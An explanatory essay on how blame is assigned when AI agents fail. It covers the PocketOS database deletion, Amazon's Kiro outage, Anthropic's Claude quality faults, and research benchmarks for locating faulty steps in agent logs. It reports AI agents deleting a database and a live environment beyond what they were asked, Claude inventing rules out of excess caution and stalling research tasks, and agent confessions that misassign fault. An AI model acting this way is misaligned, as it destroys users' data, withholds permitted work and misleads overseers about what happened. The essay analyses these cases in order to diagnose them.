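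The published confession contains no apology, although Mallett and others reported one. Crane took the confession as proof that the agent had ignored its rules, but Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* doubted that a chatbot could divide fault accurately, and added that such a forceful confession would make its writer worry that the mistake was his own.

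## Amazon's dispute over the Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon had an outage while its own engineers were using its own agent, Kiro, on its own system. Unlike Crane, who could blame two separate companies, Cursor and Railway, Amazon had no outside company to blame. People inside Amazon told a newspaper that the agent had chosen to delete the system, while Amazon said the cause was "user error".

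The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched in July 2025 and sells to customers. The outage interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending.

The Financial Times published its report on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Here "environment" has its narrower engineering meaning, a running copy of a system with its settings.

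Amazon replied the next day on its own site with a post called *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. The table combines this post with what Amazon told reporters.

| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the interruption | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What the agent did | Chose to delete and recreate the system | Neither confirmed nor denied the deletion |
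| Why it could do so | It had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Main cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | User error, "not AI" |
| Second incident | Another Amazon AI tool played a part in an earlier outage | No second event affected AWS |

A role, in AWS's terms, is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

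The two accounts could both be accurate about the events and differ only in which cause they name. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved, though it called this a coincidence, and both sides agree that the permissions mattered. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's post doesn't address whether Kiro deleted anything.

The accounts conflict over the second incident, but more narrowly than Amazon's phrase "entirely false" suggests. Jacobs writes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees linked it to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon. So Amazon acknowledged the event but denied that it belonged to AWS.

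### Would a person have deleted the system?

Amazon mainly argues that the same fault could have occurred with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is right about the permissions, since neither Kiro nor a person could have deleted the system if the engineer's role hadn't allowed it. The permissions were necessary for the outage, just as the overly powerful token was necessary for the incident at PocketOS.

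Amazon's argument shows that a person could have deleted the system, but not how likely a person would have been to do so with the same task and permissions.

| Deletions per 1,000 similar tasks | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does the task | 20 | 0 |
| Person does the task | 1 | 0 |

Amazon's argument is true with these figures, because a person occasionally makes the same mistake. Narrower permissions would prevent every deletion. But giving the tasks to people would prevent 19 of the agent's 20 deletions, so the agent's choice is also a cause. If people also deleted the system 20 times, the agent's involvement would be a coincidence.

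Amazon published neither rate. Engineers sometimes delete and rebuild a system on purpose, especially a test copy, so the choice isn't absurd. Most engineers given the same task would probably hesitate to do this to a service that customers were using, but this is a guess, because Amazon hasn't said what the task was.

The Decoder reports that Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is the right comparison, but it requires counting all changes made with and without AI, not only the ones that went wrong. Without those counts, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon looked for a difference and found none or didn't look.

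Jacobs reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, which makes a coincidence more plausible. When so many engineers use these tools, some outages will involve one by chance. That could explain why an AI tool was involved in this outage, but the Financial Times's sources made the more specific claim that the agent chose the deletion.

### Which user made the error?

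"User error" could refer to the engineer who ran Kiro or to whoever set up the role. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so the engineer may not have known about them. If an administrator had misconfigured the role, the engineer's only mistake, if any, was relying on it. Permissions are part of the environment, so Amazon effectively blamed the environment in its detailed explanation, although it blamed the user in its summary.

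Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. If the default applied, the engineer approved the deletion and shares responsibility for choosing it. If the engineer had switched the default off, they had delegated the choice to Kiro. Amazon didn't say which happened.

The current version of Kiro asks for approval less often than Amazon's description implies. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, updated in August 2026, the agent needs approval to run any command the user hasn't marked as trusted. But in its default mode it applies most file changes immediately, and the user can review them only afterwards. Deleting a cloud system would normally take a command, so the default for commands matters most here, and it fits Amazon's claim. The settings in December 2025 may have been different.

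AWS itself advises engineers not to stop at an explanation like "user error". *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes how the company reviews incidents. Reviewers ask why the problem happened, then why that cause arose, and so on for about five rounds. If they arrive at human error, they should ask why it was possible.

Amazon publicly answered the first of these questions by citing a misconfigured role. The next questions would be why the role was misconfigured and why one engineer could change a live system alone. The Financial Times's sources partly answered the latter, saying that the usual requirement for another person's approval didn't apply. Amazon may have answered both in its internal review, which it hasn't published. AWS also tells reviewers not to look for someone to blame, whereas Amazon wrote its post to dispute the newspaper's account of who was at fault.

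### What each answer would cost Amazon

Amazon made the agent, employed the user and owned the system, so each attribution had a different commercial cost.

Blaming Kiro would have damaged a product Amazon was trying to sell. GeekWire notes that a story about AI causing outages was particularly unwelcome because the company sells such agents to AWS customers. Blaming the environment could have raised doubts about the reliability of AWS, which earned $12.5 billion in operating income in the last quarter of 2025. A mistake in one engineer's permissions was the least damaging explanation for Amazon, because customers can assume they will set their own permissions correctly.

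This interest differs from individual self-serving bias because every candidate for blame belonged to Amazon. The company blamed its own staff's configuration rather than its product.

Amazon's response was strong for such a small outage. The company said no customers had asked about the interruption, yet it published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, thought Amazon's communications had shifted from "informing" to "coping". The response suggests that Amazon cared more about what was blamed for the outage than about the outage itself. But a company that sincerely believed a prominent report was wrong would also want to correct it, so the response doesn't prove bad faith.

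The newspaper's sources may have had interests too. Jacobs describes scepticism among employees about the company's push to use AI, and an employee who disliked that push might prefer an explanation that blamed the tool. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge how close they were to the events. However, one senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent work without intervention, which criticises people as much as the agent.

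Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amazon gained nothing by conceding that an AI tool was involved or that an engineer had overly broad permissions, so those points are fairly reliable. Amazon had the most reason to say that the cause was "not AI", whether or not it was true.

A user whose booking fails can face a similar problem if the agent's provider blames the user's settings. The provider has the log and may well be right, but it also has a reason to prefer that explanation. The user can ask which setting caused the failure and which step it affected, and can then check at least the setting.

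### Whether the changes fit the stated cause

After the outage, Amazon introduced what it called "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The company also gave staff more training in its AI tools, according to Jacobs.

The most direct remedy for a misconfigured role is to correct it and check similar roles. Amazon's wording on peer review could mean that a second person checks who receives access, which would address that cause. It could also mean that a second person checks each change to a live system. That review could stop a bad deletion proposed by an agent or an engineer, even when the role is too broad.

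The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. This objection is weak, because a company that found a user error would also try to prevent the next one. Amazon's changes follow the advice in AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, which lists naming human error without providing training or automation to prevent it as bad practice.

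They would make just as much sense if Amazon privately thought Kiro had chosen badly. The training is slightly harder to reconcile with a coincidence, which would give Amazon no particular reason to train people in AI tools. But the training would be reasonable if engineers had misunderstood what permissions Kiro received from them.

Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that "AI or not", such access needed peer review. Middleton's view supports Amazon's focus on access. It also suggests the fault lay in company policy rather than a single user's error.

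Kiro's developers have since described a more restricted use of an agent on live systems. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) explains that the agent investigates alarms and recommends what to do, and an engineer decides. Reading data makes up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put controls on the rest. Somarouthu doesn't present this as a response to the outage, but an agent limited in this way could not delete a system by itself.

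### The retail incidents of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, Amazon published a second rebuttal of the Financial Times, about outages on its shopping site and app. Those outages did not involve AWS, so they are not evidence of what Kiro did in December.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week. On 5 March, customers lost access to checkout, prices and account details for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon first attributed an outage that month to "a software code deployment". Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly meeting on 10 March.

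The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for that meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) notes that CNBC also reported the deletion. *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the notes also listed the use of generative AI without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor.

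Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless wrote that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error do more damage than it should have.

It's hard to see how the cause could be unrelated to AI if the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. The old wiki page, the tool's inference, the engineer's trust in it and the systems that let the error spread all seem to have contributed. But because the tool only gave advice and a person acted on it, blaming the engineer is easier to defend here than in the Kiro outage, where the agent reportedly took the harmful step itself.

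The deleted reference doesn't show which account is right. If AI tools played a part in only one incident, calling them a factor in a series was an exaggeration, and an editor had good reason to remove the reference. But someone may have removed it because it was embarrassing. The first version has some value as evidence because its author was writing for colleagues rather than the public, but drafts often include causes that a later investigation rules out.

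Internal documents reported by Business Insider and relayed by NDTV give Amazon some support. An outage on 2 March, which Amazon's AI tool Q helped to trigger, led to about 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process, and the outage that followed led to 6.3 million lost orders. If these figures are right, the outage that Q reportedly helped to trigger accounts for about 2% of the orders lost in the two outages.

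The press and Amazon also disagreed about the remedy. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denied introducing any such rule. NDTV describes a 90-day programme that requires two people to review an engineer's work before a change to any of about 335 critical systems. NDTV's account and Amazon's denial could both be true, because the two-person review applies whether or not the engineer used AI.

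## Claude's service faults of August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of faults in the servers that ran the models. These users saw only bad answers, such as code that didn't work, and Claude gives some of those even when everything is running properly. In the earlier cases, Crane could see that his data was gone and Amazon's engineers that a system was down.

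Most of what outsiders know about the faults comes from *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2025.

### Three overlapping faults

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began wrongly sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a context window of a million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and tokens are words or parts of words. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which misrouted many more requests. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

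About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because a server that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. The user cyanf guessed in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a forum discussion of the company's report, that the servers compress or skip part of the text to cope with long inputs.

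The other two faults disrupted how Claude picks its words. A model gives each possible next token a probability, then draws one at random, weighted by probability. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged there, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.

Around the same date, engineers released new code for choosing tokens. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most probable ones. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. A workaround had accidentally hidden the bug since December 2024, but the engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

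| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests | What users might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August until the fix of 4 September, which took two weeks to reach every platform | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Generally worse answers |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, to 2 September for Sonnet | Not published | Stray foreign characters, obvious errors in code |
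| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published | Odd word choices that came and went |

### What users blamed

Anthropic acknowledged the faults in stages. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice about a fault that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. He found it notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic posted *Model output quality* (2025) on its status page, announcing two bugs affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5.

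Some users thought Anthropic had weakened the models deliberately. In the Hacker News discussion *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), the user naiv wrote that the company had done it "100% on purpose" because it was short of capacity or losing money. A blog post the same day, I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), noted that the decline overlapped with new usage limits on 28 August. The blogger suspected that Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and broken something, or had lowered quality to manage demand and lied about it.

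The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reports that some people blamed users for letting conversations run too long or for working on increasingly complicated code. In the Hacker News thread where mh- complained of several bad weeks, 8note wondered whether their own company's tools had filled up the context window. Another participant, mordymoop, argued that people forgive a new model's mistakes, then give it harder work and then think it has got worse.

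These posts don't show how common each view was, because people with a complaint are more likely to post. But mattmanser reported in *Ask HN* seeing no real change, and suspected that others had merely lost their sense of wonder.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the users who suspected it of lowering quality on purpose were wrong. The company wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But the theory that it was saving computing power was close to the truth, since both word-choice faults arose from measures to make the servers faster. In the same thread as mh-, kiratp pointed out that the denial did not rule out savings that passed the company's own tests but still made answers worse.

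### Why a bad answer proved so little

An example shows how hard it was to guess correctly. Suppose Claude completes a task 90% of the time on the right server and 50% of the time on the wrong one. These two rates are invented, but the 0.8% and 16% are Anthropic's. The last column gives the number of runs needed on the affected service, and again on a healthy one, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold.

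| Requests on the wrong server | Overall success | Failures that occurred on the wrong server | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, as in early August | 89.7% | 4% | About 140,000 |
| 16%, as in the worst hour | 83.6% | 49% | About 440 |
| 100%, for a user stuck on one | 50% | 100% | About 20 |

On these figures, a user who blamed the servers for a bad answer would have been wrong about 96% of the time in early August, but only about half the time on 31 August. A user whose requests kept going to the wrong server could notice the problem within a day's work, while a colleague with the same subscription saw nothing unusual and reasonably suspected the first user's prompts.

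The overlap made it even harder for users to compare their experiences. A developer who switched from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.1 on 26 August could have avoided the routing error but encountered the corrupted output. They might then have concluded that all of Anthropic's models had got worse, or that their own project was the problem.

Visible errors are much easier to attribute. In Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), "degraded performance" means that many requests to a newer model produced errors. A user who received an error message had little reason to rewrite the prompt. Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after its first notice.

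### Comparisons that pointed to the service

Kelley's comparisons could have helped, but the obvious versions were misleading. Repeating a prompt in the same conversation would probably have sent it to the same faulty server, so the failure would have looked persistent. A new conversation might have reached a healthy server, so any change in wording would have seemed to fix the problem. The compiler bug could make an identical prompt work once and fail the next time.

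One participant in the thread, data-ottawa, had better evidence, having used Claude daily for months to write database queries. Within a few weeks, Claude had gone from needing little supervision on this task to being unreliable, and had begun inventing columns that weren't in the database. Since the user described the same routine throughout, a poor prompt was an unlikely cause. But data-ottawa could not tell from this whether the servers were at fault or the model had changed.

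The most useful comparison was to send the same prompts to the same model through another company's cloud. On Amazon's platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%. Neither platform had the corrupted output or the compiler bug. If Sonnet 4 had failed repeatedly through Anthropic but not through Google, the likely cause would have been Anthropic's servers rather than the prompt or the model. A commenter on the postmortem, extr, who used Claude Code through an employer, wrote that the tiny figure for Google's platform matched their experience.

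Several users compared models instead. Two people in mh-'s thread ran their prompts through the older Sonnet 3.7 and found it better. The comparison made the prompts a less likely cause, but it changed the model along with anything else that differed. One of the two, idonotknowwhy, also reported that Opus 3 was unaffected. Within days, however, Anthropic removed the faulty code from Opus 3 because users had reported problems consistent with the compiler bug.

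Sometimes a single answer was enough to identify a service fault. A Thai word in the middle of an English reply is so rare on a healthy service that neither a vague prompt nor a user's fading enthusiasm explains it.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand and tried the changes on a small group. It admitted that these tests didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding test that checks only whether the finished program works will miss an error that Claude made and then corrected, even though a user would have waited longer for the result. Anthropic also wrote that it had relied too much on noisy tests, whose scores vary even when nothing has changed.

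Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected them with such a routine step. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints.

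### The same pattern in 2026

Users had made similar complaints before. In 2023, according to The Decoder, they accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied any major changes after release. When Claude users complained in August 2024, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that it had not changed the model or how it was served. People who remembered these episodes had some reason to doubt the complaints of 2025.

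In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the reports to three changes the company had made to the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it at every later turn too, so Claude carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, the company instructed the model to keep its text short, and a broader test later showed a 3% drop in quality. By 20 April, it had reversed or fixed all three changes.

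As in the previous year, the changes affected different users on different dates, and Anthropic's tests and its employees' own use at first failed to reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug. The continuous server checks promised in 2025 would probably not have caught it, because the fault was in Claude Code, while the company's API (the interface through which other programs use its models) worked normally. The informative comparison this time was between Claude Code and the same model used through the API.

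Users' explanations were familiar too. Fortune (2026) discussed a shortage of computing power, citing outages and stricter limits at peak hours. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to meet demand. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a user who couldn't decide whether Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model or whether the cause was their own habit of mixing different tasks in one conversation. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), users assumed that they were causing the problem themselves.

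LeadDev also writes that Anthropic degraded the product "silently", which is too strong for the change in reasoning effort. Anthropic explained that change in a message inside Claude Code, and most users kept the new default. Anthropic did deliberately trade some quality for speed, so people who suspected a deliberate trade-off were partly right, even if demand had nothing to do with it.

### When the provider did weaken answers

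Anthropic did secretly limit Claude on one later occasion. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden restrictions on some questions about language-model research, to stop competitors from using the model to build their own. Anthropic removed the restrictions after two days, and its employee Edwin Arbus later admitted that it had been wrong not to tell users.

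In November 2026, after users had accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects, Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained it to do so. He blamed some of the behaviour on "excess caution", in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. That would be a fault in the agent. But he also admitted that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research abilities, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian news report. A user whose research project stalls therefore has more reason to suspect a deliberate limit than a user whose flight booking fails.

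Some of the accusers had questioned Claude about its behaviour. РБК-Україна quotes the company founder Drew Breunig as objecting that Claude's answers prove nothing, because the model nearly always apologises after a bad session, even if its decision was right. The PocketOS confession is weak evidence for much the same reason.

### Where the agent ends and the service begins

The 2025 faults lay in the environment, and Anthropic hadn't retrained the models. But the line between agent and environment is less clear for the two faults in word choice, because a model can't write without code that picks its words. A user who said Claude had started writing nonsense was describing the product accurately, even though the model was unchanged.

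The 2026 changes are easier to attribute to the agent, because they altered how Claude Code reasons and what the provider tells it to do. The demand for short answers was an instruction, but the user didn't write it and shouldn't be blamed for it. Mint reports that an Anthropic account nevertheless said "the models themselves didn't regress". This was probably true, but it was little help to people who had paid for Claude Code.

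The boundary between the model and the servers matters less when deciding who is responsible for the failure. Anthropic ran both and could have tested them better, while its customers could inspect neither. Users could therefore reasonably blame the company even without knowing which part had broken. Claiming that the company acted on purpose would need separate evidence.

Whether the model or the servers are at fault matters more when the user decides what to do next. Someone who thinks the model is poor will look for a different one, while someone who suspects the servers can try the same model through another cloud platform or start a new conversation. In late August 2025, a Sonnet 4 user could have avoided nearly all of the trouble by moving to Google's platform, keeping the same model and prompts.

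## Finding the faulty step when the full log is available

Claude's users could not see which server had answered them, and outsiders have only fragments of the log from PocketOS. Researchers in failure attribution study failed runs using the complete log, which records step by step what the agents did and what they received in return. They give the log to a person or a language model and ask which step went wrong. Even with the complete log, the best methods of 2026 find the right step in only about half of the runs on the field's best-known test set.

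Most of this research is about multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles, such as browsing the web or writing code, work on a task together. A user may see the team as a single product.

### What counts as the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem formally. A run, τ, is a sequence of actions in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps to follow from the correction. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

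Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the main cause, and whichever agent made it is the responsible agent.

In an invented example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday 16 October, and five agents take one step each.

| Step | What the agent did | Would correcting it have saved the task? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Retrieved a list with a Friday flight at €120 and a Saturday flight at €90 | Nothing to correct |
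| 2. Reading | Noted the €90 flight as the cheapest on Friday | Yes |
| 3. Budget | Confirmed that €90 was below the user's limit of €150 | Nothing to correct |
| 4. Booking | Bought the €90 ticket, although the payment page showed Saturday's date | Yes, by going back for the Friday flight |
| 5. Report | Told the user that it had booked a Saturday flight | Nothing to correct |

The user first learns of the mistake from the report, which is accurate. Steps 2 and 4 are both decisive errors, so the definition selects the earlier one, step 2. Choosing the earliest is only a convention, and it doesn't always identify the best repair. An agent that checked the date before paying would catch this misreading and many others.

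The definition can also count a harmless early slip as decisive, if "adjusting" the later steps means making them all correct. Suppose the search agent had misspelled the airline's name but still found the right page. Correcting the spelling and every later mistake would produce the right booking, even though the misspelling didn't cause the failure. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this by asking what would happen if the run continued from the corrected step with no further corrections. But that requires guessing what the other agents would have done, and an agent may act differently each time.

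### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues then built Who&When, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were realistic questions that require tools such as a web browser. A program generated 126 of the systems, each tailored to one question and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents. Its runs last up to 130 steps, compared with at most 10 for the generated systems.

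Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named one responsible agent and one step, explained why, and noted any doubts. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. They voted on one another's uncertain cases, sometimes disagreed, and discussed their disagreements until all three agreed. Each then checked a colleague's labels. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

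The experts settled the difficult cases together, so their labels don't show how often two people working alone would choose the same step. Several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and judging which mistake was most serious could be subjective. Some of a method's "errors" on this benchmark may be reasonable disagreements with the label.

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with GPT-4o. In the first, called all-at-once, the model read the whole log and named the agent and the step responsible for the failure. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake.

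The all-at-once method named the agent at fault most accurately, averaging 53.5% correct, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It named the faulty step correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. Reading the log step by step was the best way to find the faulty step, but it was correct only 14.2% of the time.

Knowing the correct answer to the task helped locate the faulty step. On the generated systems, the step-by-step method found 25.5% of the faulty steps with the answer and 15.3% without it. A user who can say exactly what the result should have been therefore makes it easier for anyone reading the log to find the faulty step.

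The methods were also more useful for analyzing many failures together than for diagnosing one. All three attributed failures to the web-browsing agent more often than to any other Magentic-One agent, as did the experts. A company with hundreds of failed runs could use such a tally to decide what to repair first, even though many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

### Results from 2026

Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Deng and colleagues tested eight methods on the same 184 runs, using the same model for all eight. Their own method, DeFA, traces how information passed between steps and how suspected errors spread, then chooses among those errors. This table compares DeFA with the three original methods when all four used GLM-5.2.

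| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

With two other models, DeFA found the right step in 48.9% and 50.0% of runs. The all-at-once method improves so much when answers one step off count as correct that many of its misses may be counting errors. DeFA's misses are usually larger, and in 28% of runs it was more than three steps off. Long logs are the hardest to diagnose, and DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

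In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) also tested eight methods on these runs, without giving any of them the correct answer to the task. Their method, BLADE, found the faulty step in 54.0% of the generated systems' runs and 31.0% of Magentic-One's, or about 47% overall. DeFA's higher score doesn't show that it is better, because the two teams used different models to judge the logs. The all-at-once method found 18% of the steps in Deng and colleagues' table but about 42% in Guo and colleagues' tests, a larger difference than the improvement either team reports over its strongest rival.

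In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several recent commercial models to find the fault. The models named the right step in 43 to 52% of runs by the generated systems and 25 to 39% of runs by Magentic-One. On the Magentic-One runs, Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about half the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with the DeFA and BLADE results.

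Zheng and colleagues argue that models' internal activity contains information about the fault that their answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the faulty step from the internal activity of small open models. For one of these models, Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the generated systems' runs, while the best prompting method found it in 14.3%. But only the probe had learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap could reflect what it learned about typical faulty steps in this benchmark, rather than information missing from the model's answers.

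Naming the kind of error is harder still. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of error types and checks whether the whole log supports, contradicts or leaves open each one. It then identifies which agent was responsible for the errors that the log supports. On Who&When, its highest score for naming both the agent and the error type was 7.4 out of 100. False accusations and missed errors both lower this score, called F1, so it can't be compared with the percentages above. With GPT-4.1, checking error types first raised the score for naming the type from 7.0 to 13.1, but hardly changed the score for naming the agent (42.3 to 42.9).

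Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark in which researchers insert an error into a run, so they know where it is. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text-only runs from this benchmark. Inserted errors may be more conspicuous than natural ones. Guo and colleagues found that a record kept by one of the agents revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, and they deleted that record before testing. The lower scores on natural failures are the better guide for users, whose agents fail without inserted errors.

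### How BLADE checks each handoff

A wrong statement in a log may be a new error or one copied from an earlier step. BLADE is designed to distinguish the two by checking what each agent received and how it used it. Guo and colleagues describe a real run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps carried that error into the final answer.

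BLADE first works out which steps are linked. It uses a model called Jev, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Jev answers four multiple-choice questions about each step: which earlier step the step depends on, which it repeats, which it contradicts and which it repairs. "None" is always an option. BLADE keeps the links that Jev gives a probability of at least 30%.

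It then selects the handoffs to inspect. For each step, it takes at most the two earlier steps on which that step most probably depends. Jev reads the task's requirements and the whole log, then chooses one of nine labels for how the later step used the earlier one. The labels fall into three groups:

- The step used its source faithfully, did not really use it, or left too little evidence to tell.
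- The step may have introduced an error, for example by misreading its source or treating an unchecked claim as fact.
- The step passed on an existing error or repaired it.

Finally, Jev rereads the full log along with the links and any suspicious findings, and gives every step a probability of being the decisive error. BLADE selects the most probable step, which can be one the inspection never flagged, because an agent may misread something without affecting the outcome.

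In the Lisbon example, the reading agent received a correct list and misread it, so its step should get a label from the second group. The report repeated an error from an earlier step, so it should get a label from the third. The booking agent is harder to label because it was given the wrong flight but also ignored the date on the payment page.

The inspection helps slightly. Adding its findings to the links raised by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points the share of runs in which BLADE identified the correct step, on the four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested this. On the natural Magentic-One failures, the gain amounts to two more correct runs out of 58. When BLADE flagged an agent's decision as a possible new error, that decision was the decisive one 59.5% of the time in Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, but only 11.9% of the time in the original Who&When. In a natural failure,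 most flagged steps are therefore probably not the decisive one.

### When the agents name a culprit

When agents belong to different companies, investigators often lack a complete log and have to rely on the reports each agent filed. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a six-link supply chain, from certifying raw materials to delivery at a shop. One agent handled each link and reported any problem it noticed and where it thought the problem had started. Arslan placed defects equally often at each of the first five links.

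Some defects were omissions, in which a required record was missing. When agents running GPT-4.1 Mini reported where an omission had started, they named the first link in 95% of episodes, regardless of where the defect had entered or which document was missing. Always naming the first link would be correct only one time in five. The agents were allowed to leave the origin blank but did so in only 0.2 to 0.3% of the alarms they raised. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left it blank about as rarely, but its suggestions were much more informative.

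A separate model then acted as auditor and tried to find the origin of each defect. This table shows its accuracy for the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, split by whether any agent had suggested the true origin.

| What the auditor read | An agent had suggested the true origin | No agent had suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reports | 70.5% | 4.1% |
| The same reports without the suspected origin | 55.7% | 45.2% |
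| The original documents | 76.7% | 60.3% |

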